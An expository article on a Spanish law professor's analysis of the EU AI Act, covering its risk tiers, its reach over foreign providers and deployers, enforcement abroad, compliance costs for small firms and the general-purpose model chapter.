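# Aurelio López-Tarruella on the EU AI Act's risk-based design

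## The author, the Act's risk tiers and its place in EU digital law

Aurelio López-Tarruella Martínez is professor of private international law at the University of Alicante, in Spain. He writes about how the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act affects firms, authorities and legislatures outside the Union. The Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, adopted in June 2024. Its rules vary with risk. It bans some uses of AI, sets heavy conditions on a longer list of sensitive uses, and imposes few or no duties on most AI systems. López-Tarruella accepts this design and its aims, chiefly the protection of health, safety and fundamental rights. His objections concern the law's reach abroad, the difficulty of enforcing it there, its cost to smaller European firms, and the belief that other countries will copy it.

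### López-Tarruella's work

López-Tarruella worked on software and internet law before turning to AI. The University of Alicante's staff page, *Aurelio Lopez-Tarruella Martinez*, lists a 2004 doctoral thesis on international software contracts. In 2017 he published a study of "directed activities", the test EU courts use to decide whether an online business targets customers in a given country. In 2019 he wrote a commentary on two judgments about how far an order to remove online content can reach. He returns to both problems in his work on AI. A short biography from an event on immersive media, Stereopsia's *Aurelio Lopez-Arruella* (so spelled), also lists consulting work for the World Intellectual Property Organization, the EU's own intellectual property office, the European Commission and the European Parliament.

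He also directs LVCENTINVS, a blog on intellectual property and technology law, and the university's Chair for the Responsible Development of the Metaverse. The metaverse is a term for shared virtual worlds in which people act through avatars. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, funds the chair through a research programme, according to the MetaverseUA Chair's announcement, *Meta reaches an agreement with the University of Alicante*.

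Two of his texts deal with the AI Act at length. *El futuro Reglamento de Inteligencia Artificial y las relaciones con terceros Estados* (2023), "the future AI regulation and relations with third countries", came out in June 2023, a year before the EU adopted the law. It draws on the Commission's draft of April 2021 (the 2021 proposal) and the amendments that the Council and the Parliament's committees had put forward by then, so its article numbers do not match those of the adopted law. *Claroscuros del “efecto Bruselas” del Reglamento de Inteligencia Artificial* (2025) is much shorter. It uses the final text to revisit one question from the earlier article, whether EU rules on AI will spread beyond the EU, which lawyers call the Brussels effect. *A European Regulatory Framework for the Metaverse* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and López-Tarruella Martínez, 2024) examines how well three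 EU digital laws, including the AI Act, work for virtual worlds. The two professors call it an initial assessment and refer readers to the 2023 article for the AI Act's links to firms abroad.

His field, private international law, shapes what he looks for. It deals with disputes that touch more than one country. If a Spanish retailer has a dispute with a Brazilian software company over a faulty program, the questions are which country's courts may hear the case, which country's law governs it, and whether a judgment from Alicante can be enforced in São Paulo. EU law has general rules for the first two. The Brussels I Regulation covers jurisdiction, and the Rome I and Rome II Regulations cover the law that applies to contracts and to harm outside contracts. All of these rules rely on a link to some territory. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and López-Tarruella Martínez see a paradox in this,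 since online disputes arise in a space where territories make little sense.

The AI Act adds a complication because administrative authorities, rather than courts, are its main enforcers. López-Tarruella therefore asks the same questions about them: which authority is competent, what law it may apply, and how it can collect a fine from a firm on another continent. Neither of his two main texts comments on the Act article by article. The risk tiers interest him because they impose duties and costs, without which the Act would raise no cross-border problems.

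### The tiers in the adopted Act

A firm determines its duties under the Act in two steps, as Gil Gasiola explained in *Rebuilding the pyramid* (2025). It checks whether its product meets the legal definition of an AI system and, if so, finds the risk level the Act assigns to that system. The definition covers a great deal of harmless software. The Commission concluded in its impact assessment that imposing duties on everything within the definition would be disproportionate, so the Act uses risk tiers to narrow the range of systems to which duties apply.

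Article 5 contains the prohibitions. A public authority may not, for example, use AI to score residents on their social behaviour and then treat low scorers badly in an unrelated matter. Some bans have exceptions. Police may, under strict conditions, use live face recognition in public places to search for a kidnapping victim.

Under Article 6, a system can be high-risk in two ways. The first is through Annex I, a list of EU product-safety laws. For example, AI that serves as a safety component in a lift is high-risk if the lift has to pass an outside inspection. The second is through Annex III, a list of sensitive uses such as marking exams, judging creditworthiness and selecting job applicants, which the Commission can amend without a new law. A system in an Annex III area is exempt from the high-risk duties if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only performs a narrow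 clerical task, but this exemption never applies to systems that profile people. Gil Gasiola treats exempt systems as a separate risk level because their providers still have some duties, such as documenting why they think the exemption applies.

Article 50 imposes transparency duties, such as requiring a firm that offers a chatbot to make sure users know they are dealing with a machine, unless that is obvious. The Commission's four-level pyramid diagram places these duties in a "limited risk" layer between high and minimal risk. Gil Gasiola objects that they apply alongside the other levels rather than forming a level of their own. The Act's text supports this objection, since a chatbot that interviews job applicants is a high-risk system and must also disclose that it is a machine. A breach of Article 50 also carries the same maximum fine as a breach of most high-risk duties, €15 million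 or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, compared with €35 million or 7 percent for a prohibited practice.

All other systems, such as spam filters, have no mandatory requirements of this kind. Article 95 only encourages voluntary codes of conduct for them.

General-purpose AI models have a separate chapter, Articles 51 to 56, which the legislature added late and, in López-Tarruella's view, hastily. These models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, can perform many tasks, and other firms build them into their own products. Every provider must keep technical documentation, give information to firms that build on the model, have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of the training material, though the Act relaxes some of these duties for open-source models. The most capable models count as posing systemic risk, and the Act presumes this of any model whose training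 took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Providers of these models must also test for serious dangers, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. Because the chapter covers models and the risk tiers cover systems, one product can fall under both. For example, a recruitment tool built on a language model is a high-risk system that contains a regulated model, and a different company is often responsible for each.

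In 2025, López-Tarruella divides AI into two groups instead of using the pyramid. The first contains prohibited practices, high-risk systems and systemic-risk models, where the EU's rules are strict. The second contains all other AI systems, which he notes are the majority. This division suits his purpose better because it shows where a firm pays more to operate in Europe than elsewhere. However, it leaves out ordinary general-purpose models, which also carry binding duties.

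### Who must do what: a recruitment tool

Most duties fall on either the provider or the deployer. The provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it under its own name. The deployer, which the 2021 proposal called the "user", uses the system professionally. Software that ranks job applications is high-risk under Annex III, and the exception for harmless systems does not apply because the software profiles applicants.

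The provider's work comes mostly before the first sale. Under Articles 9 to 15 it has to:

- run a risk-management process for the whole life of the system;
- examine its training data for gaps and for biases that could lead to discrimination;
- write technical documentation, and instructions that an employer can follow;
- build in automatic logs, and the means for a person to supervise the ranking and override it;
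- reach a suitable level of accuracy, robustness and security.

The provider must then assess whether the system meets these requirements. For a recruitment tool, it does this itself, so no outside body has to see the file before the product goes on sale. The provider signs a declaration of conformity, attaches the CE mark also found on toys and electrical goods, and enters the system in an EU database. After the sale, it must monitor how the tool performs and report serious incidents to the authorities.

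The employer that uses the tool has fewer duties than the provider, most of them in Article 26. It must follow the instructions, assign oversight to people with the competence and authority to do it, and make sure that any input data it controls suit the tool's purpose. It must also keep the logs for at least six months and tell applicants that an AI system is helping to decide about them. If the employer has reason to think the tool is dangerous, it must stop using it and tell the provider and the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices AI products. An employer that puts its own brand on the tool or substantially alters it becomes a provider and takes on the provider's duties. The EU has since postponed the date from which the high-risk duties apply.

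López-Tarruella uses recruitment software as an example in a cross-border case, where he notes that users and providers have different duties. He considers users' duties lighter but still important to the law's aims, so he objects where the 2021 proposal treats users less carefully than providers.

### Four features of the EU's digital laws

In the 2023 article, López-Tarruella places the AI Act in a group of laws that the Commission began to propose in 2020. The group also includes the Digital Services Act (DSA), which governs online intermediaries and platforms, and laws on digital markets and data. Together, he argues, they end the light-touch approach of the e-commerce directive of 2000. Their model is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) of 2016, and he finds four features in common. Others have made the same observation. He cites Gascón Marcén, as well as Papakonstantinou and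 De Hert, who called the pattern "GDPR mimesis". Because the AI Act resembles the GDPR, he expects it to have similar effects outside Europe.

| Feature | GDPR | Digital Services Act | AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| A regulation instead of a directive | Regulation 2016/679, successor to a directive of 1995 | Regulation 2022/2065, which amends the e-commerce directive | Regulation 2024/1689 |
| Strict conditions for doing business | A legal ground for every use of personal data; an impact assessment before risky uses | Duties of care that grow with the type and size of the service | Technical requirements and a conformity assessment before a high-risk system goes on sale |
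| National authorities as a route beside the courts | Data protection authorities; complaints under Art. 77 | Digital services coordinators; complaints under Art. 53 | Market surveillance authorities; complaints under Art. 85 |
| A European board | European Data Protection Board | European Board for Digital Services | European Artificial Intelligence Board |

A regulation applies directly everywhere in the EU, whereas a directive sets goals that each member state writes into its own law, with 27 somewhat different results. López-Tarruella points out that the newer laws are regulations like the GDPR, although the word "Act" in their titles obscures this. A firm in Seoul or Toronto therefore benefits from having one rulebook for the whole Union, although member states still choose the authorities and set some of the rules on penalties.

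His second feature, strict requirements for entering and carrying on a business, fits the AI Act better than the other two. A provider must complete a conformity assessment before putting a high-risk system on sale. Online platforms need no such assessment before they open, and the DSA mostly governs how they behave afterwards. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and López-Tarruella Martínez show how the DSA's duties accumulate for the operator of a virtual world. As an intermediary, it must name a contact point, and a legal representative if it is based outside the EU. Because it stores what users post, it must also handle notices of illegal content and give reasons when it removes something. As a platform, it must run a complaints system and protect minors, unless it is a small enterprise. With 45 million monthly users in the EU, it would join the very large platforms, which have the strictest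 duties. The two scholars thought that Roblox, Fortnite and Minecraft might qualify, but could not find how many of those games' users live in the EU. The DSA thus sets duties by a firm's type and size, whereas the AI Act classifies systems mainly by their purpose, so a five-person start-up's recruitment tool is in the same tier as a multinational's.

National authorities usually let people complain without going to court, but the 2021 proposal provided for authorities without giving individuals a right to complain to them. Academics and the EU's data protection bodies had criticised this omission, and López-Tarruella welcomed the Parliament committees' plan to add the right. Article 85 of the adopted Act includes one, but it is weaker than the GDPR's. Under the Act, the authority has to take complaints into account in its surveillance work. Under the GDPR, a data protection authority must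 tell the complainant the outcome, and the complainant can sue if it does nothing. The DSA provides another route by requiring platforms to handle complaints internally and cooperate with out-of-court settlement bodies.

Because AI is used in toys, machinery, insurance and schools, a member state will usually need several supervisory authorities, whereas data protection often needs only one. The Commission, rather than national authorities, enforces the rules for general-purpose models through its AI Office, much as it supervises the largest platforms under the DSA.

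The boards bring national authorities together at European level, and López-Tarruella notes that their roles differ from law to law. The European Data Protection Board can issue a binding decision when national data protection authorities disagree over a cross-border case, while the boards for digital services and for AI advise and coordinate. In 2023 the Parliament's committees wanted to replace the proposed AI board with a stronger "AI Office". The final law has both a board of member-state representatives and an AI Office, but the office is part of the Commission.

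## Which foreign firms the Act covers and how it can be enforced against them

Article 2(1) of the AI Act lists the firms and people to which the law applies. In the 2021 proposal the list had three points:

- (a) providers that sell AI systems in the EU or put them into service there, wherever the providers are based;
- (b) deployers located in the EU;
- (c) providers and deployers in a third country, meaning any country outside the EU, if someone uses their system's output in the EU.

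Each point depends on a connecting criterion, which is a fact, such as the place of sale, that ties a situation to a particular law. López-Tarruella devoted well over a third of his 2023 article to this paragraph. He thinks the EU is right to regulate foreign firms but chose some of its criteria badly and has few ways to make those firms comply.

### Three uses of Article 2(1)

Article 2(1) sets the criteria for which firms must comply with the Act. According to López-Tarruella, a foreign firm is not covered just because people in Europe can open its website. He traces the criteria to two older ideas in EU law: competition rules apply to conduct that affects the EU market, and consumer rules protect customers whom a business has targeted.

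Article 2(1) also determines whether a market surveillance authority may act. The Brussels I Regulation does not determine this, because it allocates cases among courts. Administrative bodies apply only their own law, so once Article 2(1) makes a Spanish authority competent over a firm in Toronto, the authority applies the AI Act.

Article 2(1) makes the authorities of all the member states competent together, so it is unclear which one should take a complaint if a foreign firm's tool rejects applicants in five member states. Pedro de Miguel Asensio, professor of private international law at the Complutense University of Madrid, had noticed the same peculiarity in the GDPR. Under the Parliament committees' 2023 draft, people could complain in the country where they lived, where they worked or where the alleged breach took place. Article 85 of the adopted Act omits this list and mentions only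 the "relevant" authority.

Article 2(1) also matters when foreign law governs a contract. Suppose a German employer buys a recruitment tool from a Californian provider under a contract that chooses Californian law, and the tool keeps none of the logs that the AI Act requires. If the employer sues in Germany, the court must respect that choice of law under the Rome I Regulation, with an exception for overriding mandatory provisions. These are rules so important to a state's public interests that its courts apply them even when foreign law governs the dispute. López-Tarruella has no doubt that the AI Act qualifies, because its first recital emphasises health, safety and fundamental rights. The German court would therefore apply the logging rule on top of Californian law, provided that the case falls within Article 2(1).

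De Miguel Asensio (2025), in *Reglamento (UE) 2024/1689 de Inteligencia Artificial y Derecho internacional privado*, takes the same view of the adopted Act, citing the 2023 article. The practical value is limited, though, because Rome I binds only courts in the EU. If the contract also sends disputes to a court in San Francisco, that court has no duty to apply the logging rule. The Act also gives injured people no right to compensation, as de Miguel Asensio points out, whereas the GDPR and the Digital Services Act both do. The Commission has withdrawn its proposed AI liability directive, so a claimant has to sue under some other law, such as the EU's 2024 product liability directive, and use the breach of the AI Act to support the claim.

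Lawyers therefore first find the national law that governs a dispute, then check which EU digital laws override it. Tobias Lutzi, who studied the problem in the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, wanted those laws to contain an extra conflict-of-laws rule naming the national law to apply alongside them. López-Tarruella thinks this would make things worse, because the same reasoning would call for such a rule in every EU digital law, and courts would have to decide each time whether to use the general regulations or the special rule. He adds that courts have always had to look out for overriding provisions, and that the digital laws only make them more common. His reply is convincing for civil courts, which can already use Rome I and Rome II to identify the applicable national law. It is less convincing for the authorities, which still lack a clear rule on which member state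 should act. The adopted Article 2(1) contains no rule like the one Lutzi wanted.

### Why the Act reaches abroad

López-Tarruella gives two reasons for covering foreign firms, both from the tenth recital of the 2021 proposal. The first is that people in the EU need the same protection wherever an AI system comes from. The second is that foreign firms would have a considerable advantage in the European market if only their European rivals had to meet the strict requirements. He therefore finds some critics' objection in principle to the proposal's extraterritorial reach hard to sustain.

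López-Tarruella rejects a third ground for the Act's wide reach, which several German scholars had offered: that it stops European firms from moving abroad to escape the rules. They argue that a firm that moves to Singapore but keeps selling in the EU gains nothing, because the Act still applies to it. López-Tarruella replies that firms have two other options. They can decide not to invest in AI, or they can move abroad and stop selling in Europe altogether, which would also deprive European businesses of their products. The two positions are more compatible than he allows. Wide reach does remove the incentive to leave and sell back into the EU, as the German scholars said, but it cannot make a firm stay and invest, as he points out. Whether a firm does so depends on how much the rules cost.

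López-Tarruella objected more narrowly that the Act should not apply where a situation has so little to do with the EU that none of the interests the Act protects is at stake. He thought points (b) and (c) would extend it to such cases. The list changed a good deal before adoption. The middle column below combines the amendments that the Council and the Parliament's committees had proposed by mid-2023.

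| Covered by Article 2(1) | 2021 proposal | Amendments by mid-2023 | Adopted Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Providers selling in the EU | Yes, wherever based | Same | Same, plus providers of general-purpose AI models |
| Deployers in the EU | If located there | If established or located there | If established or located there |
| Providers and deployers in third countries | If the output is used in the EU | If the output is intended for use in the EU, or a member state's law applies under public international law | If the output is used in the EU; "intended" appears only in recital 22 |
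| EU firms exporting prohibited systems | No | Yes | No |
| Affected people in the EU | Not mentioned | If a system marketed or put into service in the EU harmed them | Yes, without that condition |

The 2026 amendments changed other parts of Article 2 but not this list, as the current text in Holistic AI's *Article 2 Scope* shows.

López-Tarruella accepts point (a), since a provider that sells in the EU has clearly chosen the European market. The committees' wording left out people harmed by a system run from abroad, which he found inconsistent with point (c). The adopted version includes these affected people, as he wanted. Their entry is odd because it names people the law protects, while the rest of the list names those who must obey it. De Miguel Asensio takes this as a sign that the Act should apply only where it matters to people in the EU.

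### The visiting professional and the exporter

Point (b) covers any deployer "located" in the EU. Read literally, López-Tarruella points out, this includes a professional who lives in a third country and, while in Europe on holiday or business, uses an AI system for work that will have effects only outside the EU. An example would be a Chilean recruiter who uses an AI system in a Madrid hotel to rank candidates for a job in Santiago. López-Tarruella proposed limiting point (b) to deployers with an establishment or habitual residence in the EU. The legislature added "established" but kept "located", so his objection still applies. It is hard to imagine an authority pursuing the recruiter, but she would be relying on its good sense, because the Act does not exempt her.

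His other objection to point (b) matters more commercially. The Act covers a Spanish company that uses exam-marking software to mark exams for Moroccan schools, but not one that builds such software and sells it only in Morocco, although the first company's link with the EU is no stronger. López-Tarruella thought the Act could end this difference by making European providers follow the rules abroad too, or by covering deployers only when the output is used in the EU.

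The Parliament's committees proposed that EU firms should not export systems prohibited at home. They had some reason to, since Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius had reported that European companies were developing systems for foreign governments that the proposed Act would have banned in Europe. López-Tarruella accepted that an export ban suited the EU's wish to spread its values, but thought it left the unequal treatment in place and handicapped European providers abroad. The adopted Act has no such ban, so it does not stop a European firm from selling a foreign government a social-scoring system that it could not sell in Europe, yet it still covers deployers who work only for clients abroad. De Miguel Asensio also has doubts about point (b), partly because it may harm European competitiveness, and suggests reading it flexibly where the deployment takes place entirely in third countries.

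### The US provider and its Canadian customer

In López-Tarruella's most important example of point (c), a US company sells an AI system to a Canadian company, which uses it to select staff for employers around the world, including some in the EU. Both companies come under the Act, and European authorities can fine them. López-Tarruella finds this entirely justified for the Canadian company, because it directs its business at European clients. The US company never sought business in Europe and could not foresee what its customer would do. To be safe, it would have to monitor whether each buyer has European clients, which he calls clearly disproportionate.

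López-Tarruella drew here on de Miguel Asensio (2021), who doubted in *Propuesta de Reglamento sobre inteligencia artificial* that an online provider controls where people use its output. The Commission included point (c) to prevent evasion. Recital 22 of the adopted Act describes an EU company that hires a firm in a third country to run a high-risk system there and send back the results. The Canadian company is in the same position as that firm, but the recital gives little guidance on a supplier one step further back in the supply chain.

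The adopted point (c) still applies whenever the output "is used in the Union", but the recital now refers to output "intended" for use in the EU. In 2023, when the committees wanted "intended" in the article itself, López-Tarruella thought the word would seem to widen the rule by covering firms before anyone in Europe had used their output, though he expected little practical difference. De Miguel Asensio, by contrast, takes the word as support for a narrower rule, under which the whole Act would not apply to a provider that could not have foreseen the European use.

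The recital does not settle whose intention counts. The Act still covers the US company if the Canadian company's plans are enough, but not if the US company itself must have intended the European use. De Miguel Asensio's narrower reading is more sensible, since without it the word adds almost nothing for providers. But a recital can only guide the interpretation of an article, and a court could hold that the article is clear enough without it, so a cautious US provider cannot yet rely on his reading. López-Tarruella did not reopen the matter in 2025. He called the Act's wide scope justified in most cases and referred readers to de Miguel Asensio's article.

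### Testing his redraft

López-Tarruella proposed deleting point (c) and rewriting point (b) to cover deployers anywhere in the world when the output is used in the EU. The Act would then cover providers only if they sell in the EU. These two edits would exempt the US company, keep the Canadian one covered, and resolve the problems of the visiting recruiter and the unequal treatment of European deployers.

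Under the redraft, the US company would owe none of a provider's duties, which include checking the training data for bias, writing the technical documentation and carrying out the conformity assessment. The Canadian company would owe only a deployer's duties, such as following the instructions and keeping the logs, and these depend on a provider having written adequate instructions and built a system that keeps logs. The employer in Lyon receives a shortlist without operating the system, so it may not count as a deployer. A French applicant could lose a job because of software that nobody had tested for bias, without any company in the chain breaking the law. The redraft would also give a provider a reason to sell to an affiliate in Canada and let the affiliate serve Europe, which is the kind of evasion point (c) was meant to stop.

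An additional rule would close most of this gap by letting deployers use a high-risk system for European clients only if the provider has completed the conformity assessment. The Canadian company would then ask for proof of the assessment before buying, and the US company could decide whether the sale justified completing one. De Miguel Asensio's approach would have a similar effect without new legislation. The Act would apply to a provider that offered its services for use in the EU, but not to one that had no way of knowing its system would be used there.

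The adopted text has its own gap, because it does not make clear when the US company in López-Tarruella's example must complete the conformity assessment, its main duty under the Act. Point (c) brings the company under the Act. But a provider has to complete the assessment before it places a system on the market, which the Act defines as the EU market, or puts it into service in the EU, and the company does neither.

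### Collecting a fine abroad

The Canadian company might ignore a fine from a Spanish authority. If its system had reached Spain through an importer or distributor, the authority could pursue that business instead, since both must check high-risk systems before passing them on. A firm that serves clients online has no such intermediary. The authority's decision has effect only in Spain. Other member states can adopt the same measures, but none of them can act in Canada.

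A court judgment might be easier to enforce abroad than an administrative decision. Countries have treaties and domestic rules for enforcing each other's judgments in civil and commercial matters, but López-Tarruella explains that these do not extend to decisions of administrative bodies. He also borrows a criticism of the GDPR from Dan Svantesson, a scholar of internet jurisdiction, who argued that a law covering far more firms than authorities can ever pursue will be enforced selectively, and that this damages the EU's standing abroad. The adopted Act did not close this gap between coverage and enforcement.

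The proposal's main solution was the authorised representative, a person or firm in the EU that a foreign provider appoints to deal with the authorities for it. López-Tarruella gave three reasons for doubting that this would be enough.

López-Tarruella's first objection was that a foreign provider's representative carried no liability. The Digital Services Act lets authorities hold a representative liable for the foreign firm's breaches, and the GDPR's recitals also provide for enforcement against representatives. The adopted AI Act makes representatives liable for neglecting their own duties, but not for the provider's breaches. Article 99 allows fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover for this neglect. The duties, set out in Article 22, are verifying that the provider has done the conformity assessment, keeping the documents for ten years and cooperating with the authorities.

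He also pointed out that a provider could pass the conformity assessment without a representative, or appoint one and dismiss it afterwards. The adopted Act makes this harder. Importers must check that the provider has appointed a representative, and a representative that believes the provider is breaking the law must resign and tell the authority why. Under Article 83, if a provider fails to appoint a representative and does not correct this in time, the authority can restrict the system or remove it from the market. The law became weaker on fines, however. The 2021 proposal set fines of up to €20 million or 4 percent of turnover for this failure and most other breaches. Article 99 as adopted in 2024 does not list it among the breaches that carry the €15 million maximum, so each member state sets the penalty.

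The legislature did not address his remaining objection, that deployers need not appoint a representative. The Canadian company therefore needs no representative in Europe, even though it is the one firm in his example that he thinks the Act should certainly cover. The US company may not need one either, because Article 22 requires the appointment before a provider makes its system available on the EU market.

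Where fines cannot be enforced against a foreign firm, López-Tarruella looked for measures that work inside the EU. An authority can order a firm to correct or withdraw a system, and Article 79 of the adopted Act gives the firm at most 15 working days to do so. If the firm does nothing, the authority can ban the system from its national market, and the ban stands unless another member state or the Commission objects within three months. For a firm that works online, he argued, such measures must include orders to internet companies to block access from the EU. He criticised the proposal for hardly regulating this. The only explicit basis he found was in the EU's 2019 market surveillance regulation, which allows blocking only against a serious risk and when nothing else works. Article 79 does not mention blocking either.

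De Miguel Asensio considers blocking especially suitable online. He would allow it even against a provider that could not foresee the European use, although he would not apply the Act as a whole to that provider. Blocking would hurt a foreign chatbot company with many European customers, but it would do little to a recruitment firm in Toronto that emails its shortlists. In that case, the authority's best option is probably to put pressure on the firm's European client.

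### Complaints, and who enforces in 2026

López-Tarruella found that the 2021 proposal lacked a right to complain. Article 85 added one for any person or company with grounds to suspect a breach, whereas the committees' draft required that the AI system relate to the complainant. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation from the deployer when a high-risk system has contributed to a decision that seriously affects them. The rejected French applicant could ask the Canadian company how the tool affected the outcome, and complain if it did not reply, but neither right gives the authority any more power in Canada.

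The largest change since López-Tarruella wrote is in who enforces the Act. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) makes the Commission's AI Office solely responsible for most systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model. The office is also in charge of AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. This settles which authority is competent for many of the biggest foreign firms. The office can act on complaints and make a firm's promises binding. It can fine breaches that Article 99 does not list, which should include failure to appoint a representative, and add daily penalties of up to 5 percent of a firm's average daily income or turnover. It also has the blocking power from the 2019 regulation.

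The AI Office can inspect only premises in the EU, and its fines are no easier to collect in Canada than a Spanish authority's. The reform should work best against large companies with offices and money in Europe, which were not the hardest to enforce the Act against. It could also put the two companies in López-Tarruella's example under different supervisors. If the US company built its tool on its own general-purpose model, the AI Office would supervise it, while national authorities would still supervise the Canadian company as an independent deployer.

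Nobody has been able to test his example in practice. The 2026 regulation postponed the high-risk duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. As of December 2026, an authority therefore cannot fine either company for breaching them, and the duty to appoint a representative for a high-risk system starts on the same dates. The prohibitions may be tested earlier. The same regulation bans AI systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, and a small firm with no assets in Europe could offer such a service online from almost anywhere.

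## Costs, small firms and general-purpose models in the adopted Act

Both European and foreign firms will have to pay to comply with the high-risk duties, which worried López-Tarruella from the start. The 2021 proposal listed legal certainty for investment and innovation among its objectives, alongside safety and fundamental rights, and in 2023 he wanted a better balance between them. He thought high compliance costs would raise prices for European consumers and could deter firms from digital projects altogether. Following the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo, he also criticised the proposal for having only three articles, 53 to 55, that promoted innovation. They dealt with regulatory sandboxes, in which firms develop and test AI systems with guidance from an authority, with the reuse of personal data in those sandboxes, and with some help for small firms.

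The adopted Act has seven such articles (57 to 63), and the 2026 amendments added another. But the number of articles is a poor measure of cost, since one good exemption can save a firm more than several testing schemes.

### The €31 billion estimate

López-Tarruella quoted a cost estimate by Benjamin Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favours light regulation of technology. *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (2021) put the cost at €31 billion over five years and predicted that investment in AI would fall by almost 20 percent. López-Tarruella did not examine how Mueller had arrived at these figures.

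Mueller had started from a study the Commission ordered for its impact assessment. Its researchers estimated that a high-risk system costing €170,000 would need about €29,000 of compliance work, or 17 percent, and Mueller applied that rate to forecast spending on all AI in Europe. Moritz Laurer, Andrea Renda and Timothy Yeung of the Centre for European Policy Studies, which had worked on the study, replied the same year that he had misread it. The 17 percent applied only to high-risk systems, and only to firms that did not already meet any of the requirements. The first restriction alone would cut Mueller's €31 billion to about €3 billion if a tenth of the spending went on high-risk systems. The Commission expected between 5 and 15 percent of AI applications to be high-risk.

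The Commission's figures in the 2021 proposal were lower still. For a €170,000 system, the Commission expected a provider to spend €6,000 to €7,000 on meeting the requirements and another €3,000 to €7,500 on verification, a total of 5 to 9 percent of the system's value. All of these figures are forecasts, because the high-risk duties do not yet apply.

Average costs also understate the burden on small firms. The largest item in the Commission's study was the quality management system, the written procedures a provider uses to control design, testing and record-keeping. Building one from scratch would cost between €193,000 and €330,000. A large manufacturer of medical devices already has such a system and spreads its cost over many products, whereas a start-up with one recruitment tool must fund one from that tool's sales. Mueller's total is far too high, but López-Tarruella had good reason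 to worry about small firms.

### Do the same rules bind every firm?

In 2025 López-Tarruella stated his standard more exactly, saying that the Act's aims justify it but that it should achieve them while hindering innovation and the freedom to do business as little as possible. This is close to the EU's general principle of proportionality, which requires a legislature to choose the least onerous of several suitable measures.

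López-Tarruella objects that the AI Act's rules are "symmetrical", meaning they bind firms of all sizes alike. He does not claim that the Act overburdens AI in general, since most systems fall outside its strict rules. The Digital Markets Act, by contrast, applies only to "gatekeepers", a handful of very large platform companies, and the Digital Services Act varies its duties partly by firm size.

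He supports the charge with the 2024 report on European competitiveness that Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, wrote for the Commission. Draghi counted around 100 EU laws focused on technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks. He recommended studying how such laws affect small companies so that they could be excluded from rules that only large companies can follow. López-Tarruella is not surprised by this recommendation, though he does not ask for an exemption himself.

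He also warns that firms may move AI development out of the EU, quoting Draghi's finding that close to 30 percent of Europe's "unicorns", start-ups that came to be worth over a billion dollars, moved their headquarters abroad between 2008 and 2021. This is weak evidence about the AI Act because the Commission only proposed the Act in 2021, and Draghi linked the departures to American venture capital as well as European regulation.

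The text of the Act does not fully support the criticism that it treats large and small firms alike. Article 62 gives small firms priority access to sandboxes and requires assessment bodies to consider a firm's size when setting fees. Article 63, as adopted, let microenterprises, which have fewer than ten staff, set up a simpler quality management system. Article 99(6) makes the largest difference. The usual maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of turnover, whichever is higher for a large company and whichever is lower for a small or medium-sized one, so a start-up with a turnover of €2 million risks a fine of at most €60,000.

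The threshold in Article 51 for general-purpose models also works as a rough test of a developer's size. An Nvidia H100, a chip widely used to train AI, performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so reaching the threshold of 10²⁵ operations takes about 7 million chip-hours. At $2 to $3 an hour, that would cost $14 million to $21 million, before salaries and failed experiments. Few small firms can spend that much on one model, although the cost falls as chips improve.

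The charge does hold for the technical requirements in Articles 9 to 15, under which a start-up must examine its training data for bias just as a multinational must. Whether this is a fault depends on where the danger comes from. A social network can distort public debate because millions of people use it, so grading its duties by number of users also grades them by risk. Recruitment software, by contrast, can discriminate against an applicant whatever the size of the firm that built it. Exempting small providers would remove an obstacle by removing protection, which López-Tarruella's own standard does not allow. Simpler forms, lower fees and smaller fines fit that standard much better.

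### The late chapter on general-purpose models

López-Tarruella also argues that binding law goes out of date faster than voluntary guidance, which a government can revise as the technology changes. His example is the Act itself. The 2021 proposal sorted systems by intended purpose, but large language models have no single purpose, and after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 the legislature could no longer rely on those categories to cover them. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note on the law's timetable, the Council and the Parliament added the chapter that regulates general-purpose models by capability.

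The example shows that the Commission's categories were out of date before they became law. It is weaker evidence against binding rules in general, because the legislature corrected the draft in time and voluntary guidance organised by purpose would have had the same gap.

The haste may have done more harm to the chapter's contents. In *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, the legal scholar Ebers argues that the amount of computation is a poor guide to danger, because smaller models can be just as risky and risk also depends on how people use a model. He adds that France and Germany lobbied for a computation threshold that would spare their own start-ups, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law, and can class a model below it as posing systemic risk. A provider above the threshold can argue that its model poses no such risk. The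 chapter may therefore remain useful even if the threshold soon becomes outdated.

### Codes, guidelines and sandboxes

López-Tarruella expected codes of practice, Commission guidelines and regulatory sandboxes to make compliance easier, above all for small firms. He also counted on the Commission's powers to clarify and update the rules. Most of this was still to come when he wrote.

The code for general-purpose models was the first major test. Independent experts wrote it, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks after the Act's deadline and three weeks before the duties began. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. By August 2025 the signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.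 Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

Most of the leading Western developers thus accepted a common reading of a vague chapter within months, roughly as López-Tarruella had hoped. But signing a code gives a firm only limited certainty. The European Parliament and Council noted in 2026 that such codes "have limited legal effect" and do not create a presumption of conformity, under which an authority must treat a firm as compliant unless it can show otherwise. A provider may still cite the code as evidence. The 2026 regulation also removed the Commission's power to approve codes through a binding act, on the ground that this was unnecessary.

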